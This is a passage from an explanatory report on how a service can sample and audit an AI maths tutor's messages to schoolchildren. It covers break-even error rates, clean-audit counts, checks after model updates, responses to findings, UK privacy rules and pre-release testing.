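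Dodge's way of choosing f, the fraction of items inspected, is also useful for reviewing messages after they are sent. He started by deciding how many items could go by after a sudden rise in faults before inspectors noticed. Suppose a service wants a 95% chance of noticing within 100,000 messages that serious errors have risen to 1 in 1,000. Reviewers who never miss an error would have to read 3% of messages. Over those 100,000 messages, the tutor will make about 100 serious errors.

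### When could a service stop checking every message?

Lijo argues that a claim that an AI's work needs no review should rest on a count of clean audits. The number of audits depends on the break-even rate, q, below which checking costs more time than it saves. In his example, finding an error takes five minutes on average, repairing it takes ten, and missing it costs 600, so

q = 5 ÷ (600 − 10) = 0.85%.

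Someone has to audit real drafts to show that the error rate is below q. By the rule of three, 95% confidence requires auditing about 3 ÷ q drafts and finding no errors, which is 352 drafts in this example.

The break-even rate relies on five assumptions:

- A draft contains at most one error that matters.
- The chance that the checker still hasn't found the error falls exponentially with time.
- A repaired draft is sound.
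- The checker aims to minimise total time, including the time that missed errors cost other people.
- The checker decides in advance how long to spend and doesn't stop at the first problem.

The count of 352 clean audits is also enough only if the auditors catch every error. If they catch half, they need about 700. The count applies only to one kind of task, so clean audits in algebra don't justify leaving statistics unchecked.

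For a tutor, the answer depends mostly on the kind of error. If checking a message for a wrong median takes half a minute, and undoing the error later takes 59 minutes longer than fixing it immediately, the break-even rate is again 0.85%, and a few hundred clean audits are enough to show that the service could stop checking. A missed disclosure of abuse is much worse. Measuring that harm in minutes is artificial, but if it were set at 100,000 minutes, the break-even rate would be 0.0005%. The service would then need about 600,000 clean messages, or 5,000 hours of reading, to show that it could stop checking.

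Lijo's model also implies that checking a random share of messages is a poor way to protect individual students. If the error rate is above q, every message is worth checking, and if it is below q, no message is worth checking just to protect the student who receives it. A sample is still worth paying for because one finding can lead to a fix that helps thousands of later students, and because the service would otherwise not notice if the error rate rose above q again.

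### When to read more

A service should review more of the tutor's outputs whenever it changes the model, the instructions, the teaching material, the subjects or the age of its students. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) lists similar triggers for repeating tests, including a new model version, edited prompts and a major update to the documents a system searches. *R-BED* (2026) treats every change as a new claim that needs its own evidence, even when the change is to add human review. A new age group calls for more review because a clean record in algebra with fifteen-year-olds is weak evidence of how the tutor talks to nine-year-olds.

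An upgrade that improves a model overall can still introduce new mistakes. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, compared old and new versions of small models that anyone can download. In one upgrade, accuracy on a large set of mathematics problems rose by 7.5 percentage points, but the new version answered incorrectly 5.2% of the problems that the old one had solved. No single warning sign reliably predicted which answers would get worse. The best current models are much stronger, so the 5.2% may not apply to them.

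A service can find such mistakes by putting the same past questions to both versions and having reviewers read only the cases where the final answers differ, rather than a random sample. For questions with one right answer, these cases will include every one that the old version got right and the new version gets wrong.

After that, the service can release the new version gradually. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) recommends sending 5–10% of traffic to a changed prompt for 24 to 48 hours and going back to the old one if results get worse. In the example, 5% of traffic for two days is about 14,000 messages, and reviewers could read 3,000 of them in 25 hours. If they found no serious errors, the upper limit on the new version's serious error rate would be 0.1% before the other 95% of traffic moved to it. Reviewers have to read the messages because the paper suggests watching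 speed, error rates and user feedback, and a wrong median stated confidently may not affect any of these.

### What should follow a finding

If a reviewer finds that the tutor ignored a sign of danger, somebody should contact the school's safeguarding lead at once and investigate the cause afterwards. If the mistake is a wrong median, a second person can confirm it before anyone acts.

The next step is to look for other students who received the same mistake. One error in a random 1% sample represents about 100 in the week's messages on average, though the true number could be far from that. In one variant of Dodge's plan, inspectors who find a fault recheck all the items produced around it. Related errors are more likely to be in messages on the same topic from the same version of the tutor than in messages sent at the same time. Software can find every conversation about medians and recalculate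 the answers, but for a missed sign of danger, people or a language model would have to reread what students wrote.

After developers fix a fault, reviewers need to read many new messages on the same topic to check that the fix worked. If 2% of explanations of the median were wrong before the fix, finding no errors in 150 new ones shows only that the rate is probably no higher than 2%. Showing that it is probably no higher than 0.2% takes about 1,500 explanations without an error.

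The students who received the wrong explanation also need a correction quickly, before they use the wrong method in a test. The next time they log in, the tutor could show them both what it said and what is right, and their teacher could get a list of who was affected.

A review that aims to find faults doesn't have to produce an error rate. *MATRI* (2026) describes a weekly review of conversations with an assistant that answers questions about maternal health. Reviewers look for missed emergencies, unnecessary alarms, calculation errors and failures to use what the user said earlier. They record patterns and examples and recommend changes. The team changed the procedure as it discovered new kinds of failure and did not use the results to estimate a safety rate. That was sensible, because reviewers can find more failures as they learn what to look for, even if the assistant hasn't got worse.

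### Adults reading children's conversations

Even at a low review rate, adults will read part of most students' conversations. Suppose the million weekly messages go to 100,000 students, ten each, so that each student receives 400 over a 40-week school year. At a 1% review rate, there is a 98% chance that a reviewer reads at least one of a student's 400 messages, usually along with some of what the student wrote. If reviewers read 3,000 random messages a week, the chance is still 70%. Most of these students' conversations will contain nothing wrong. Critics of random tax audits similarly object that the audits burden people who paid what they owed.

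The Department for Education expects developers to assess a product's risks to people's data during development and throughout its life. Its standards also cite the children's code from the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, which says children should be clearly told if they are being monitored. A product should repeat its privacy notice at regular intervals, in language suited to the child's age. For a tutor with human review, the notice should say plainly that a person may read the conversation. Some students may then write less about their problems, while others may write more because they hope an adult will see it.

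Under the standards, a service that keeps personal information for monitoring and safeguarding should not use it for anything else. Checking the mathematics may not count as monitoring, so a service should settle that before it starts. Developers also need permission to use students' own work to improve a product, from a parent or guardian if the student is under 18. A reviewer who finds an error in a conversation about a child's essay therefore can't copy the conversation into a test set without that permission. Staff can instead write a new question that triggers the same fault.

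A service can make review less intrusive by hiding names from reviewers, showing them only as much of a conversation as they need, and recording who opened it. But it must still be able to link a conversation to a student, so that it can send a correction or alert a school. A few authorised staff who aren't reviewers could hold that link. The more old conversations a service deletes, the fewer it can search when it discovers a fault months later.

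### Should the money go on testing before release instead?

There is a good case for testing the tutor on conversations written by staff. Tests can find a fault before it reaches any student, and nobody has to read a child's messages. Staff can also focus the tests on rare dangers. Suppose they write 1,000 conversations in which a child hints at abuse, and the tutor mishandles 5% of them. At 30 seconds for each of the tutor's replies, reviewers can read them all in a little over eight hours, with about 50 failures to find. A random sample of real messages might not contain one such failure for months. Under the Department for Education's standards, developers are also expected to test each new version sufficiently before release.

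The main objection is that tests cover only what somebody thought of. In the study by Xiao and colleagues, the educators who built chatbots had tried only about a quarter of the kinds of adversarial request that real users later made. A tutor can also change after it passes its tests. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) reports that a piece of code written by one model passed every test one day and failed one the next, which the researchers took as a sign that the provider had changed something without announcing it. The trial was small and run by hand, and a model's output can vary between runs anyway, so this is weak evidence about how often such changes happen.

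Tests also can't measure how often errors occur in real use, because staff choose the questions. Good benchmark scores can't replace Lijo's clean audits, which have to come from the AI's actual work.

Before a launch or a major change, a service should spend most of its review budget on tests, since they are the cheapest way to find dangers that staff can predict. Once students are using the tutor, the service can keep reading a few thousand random messages from each version and turn the faults it finds into new tests. In the example, the random sample takes 25 of the 83 hours. If the service has to cut hours, it could reduce the sample to 1,000 messages. This would save about 17 hours a week, but the upper limit on the fault rate when reviewers find no faults would rise to 0.3%.
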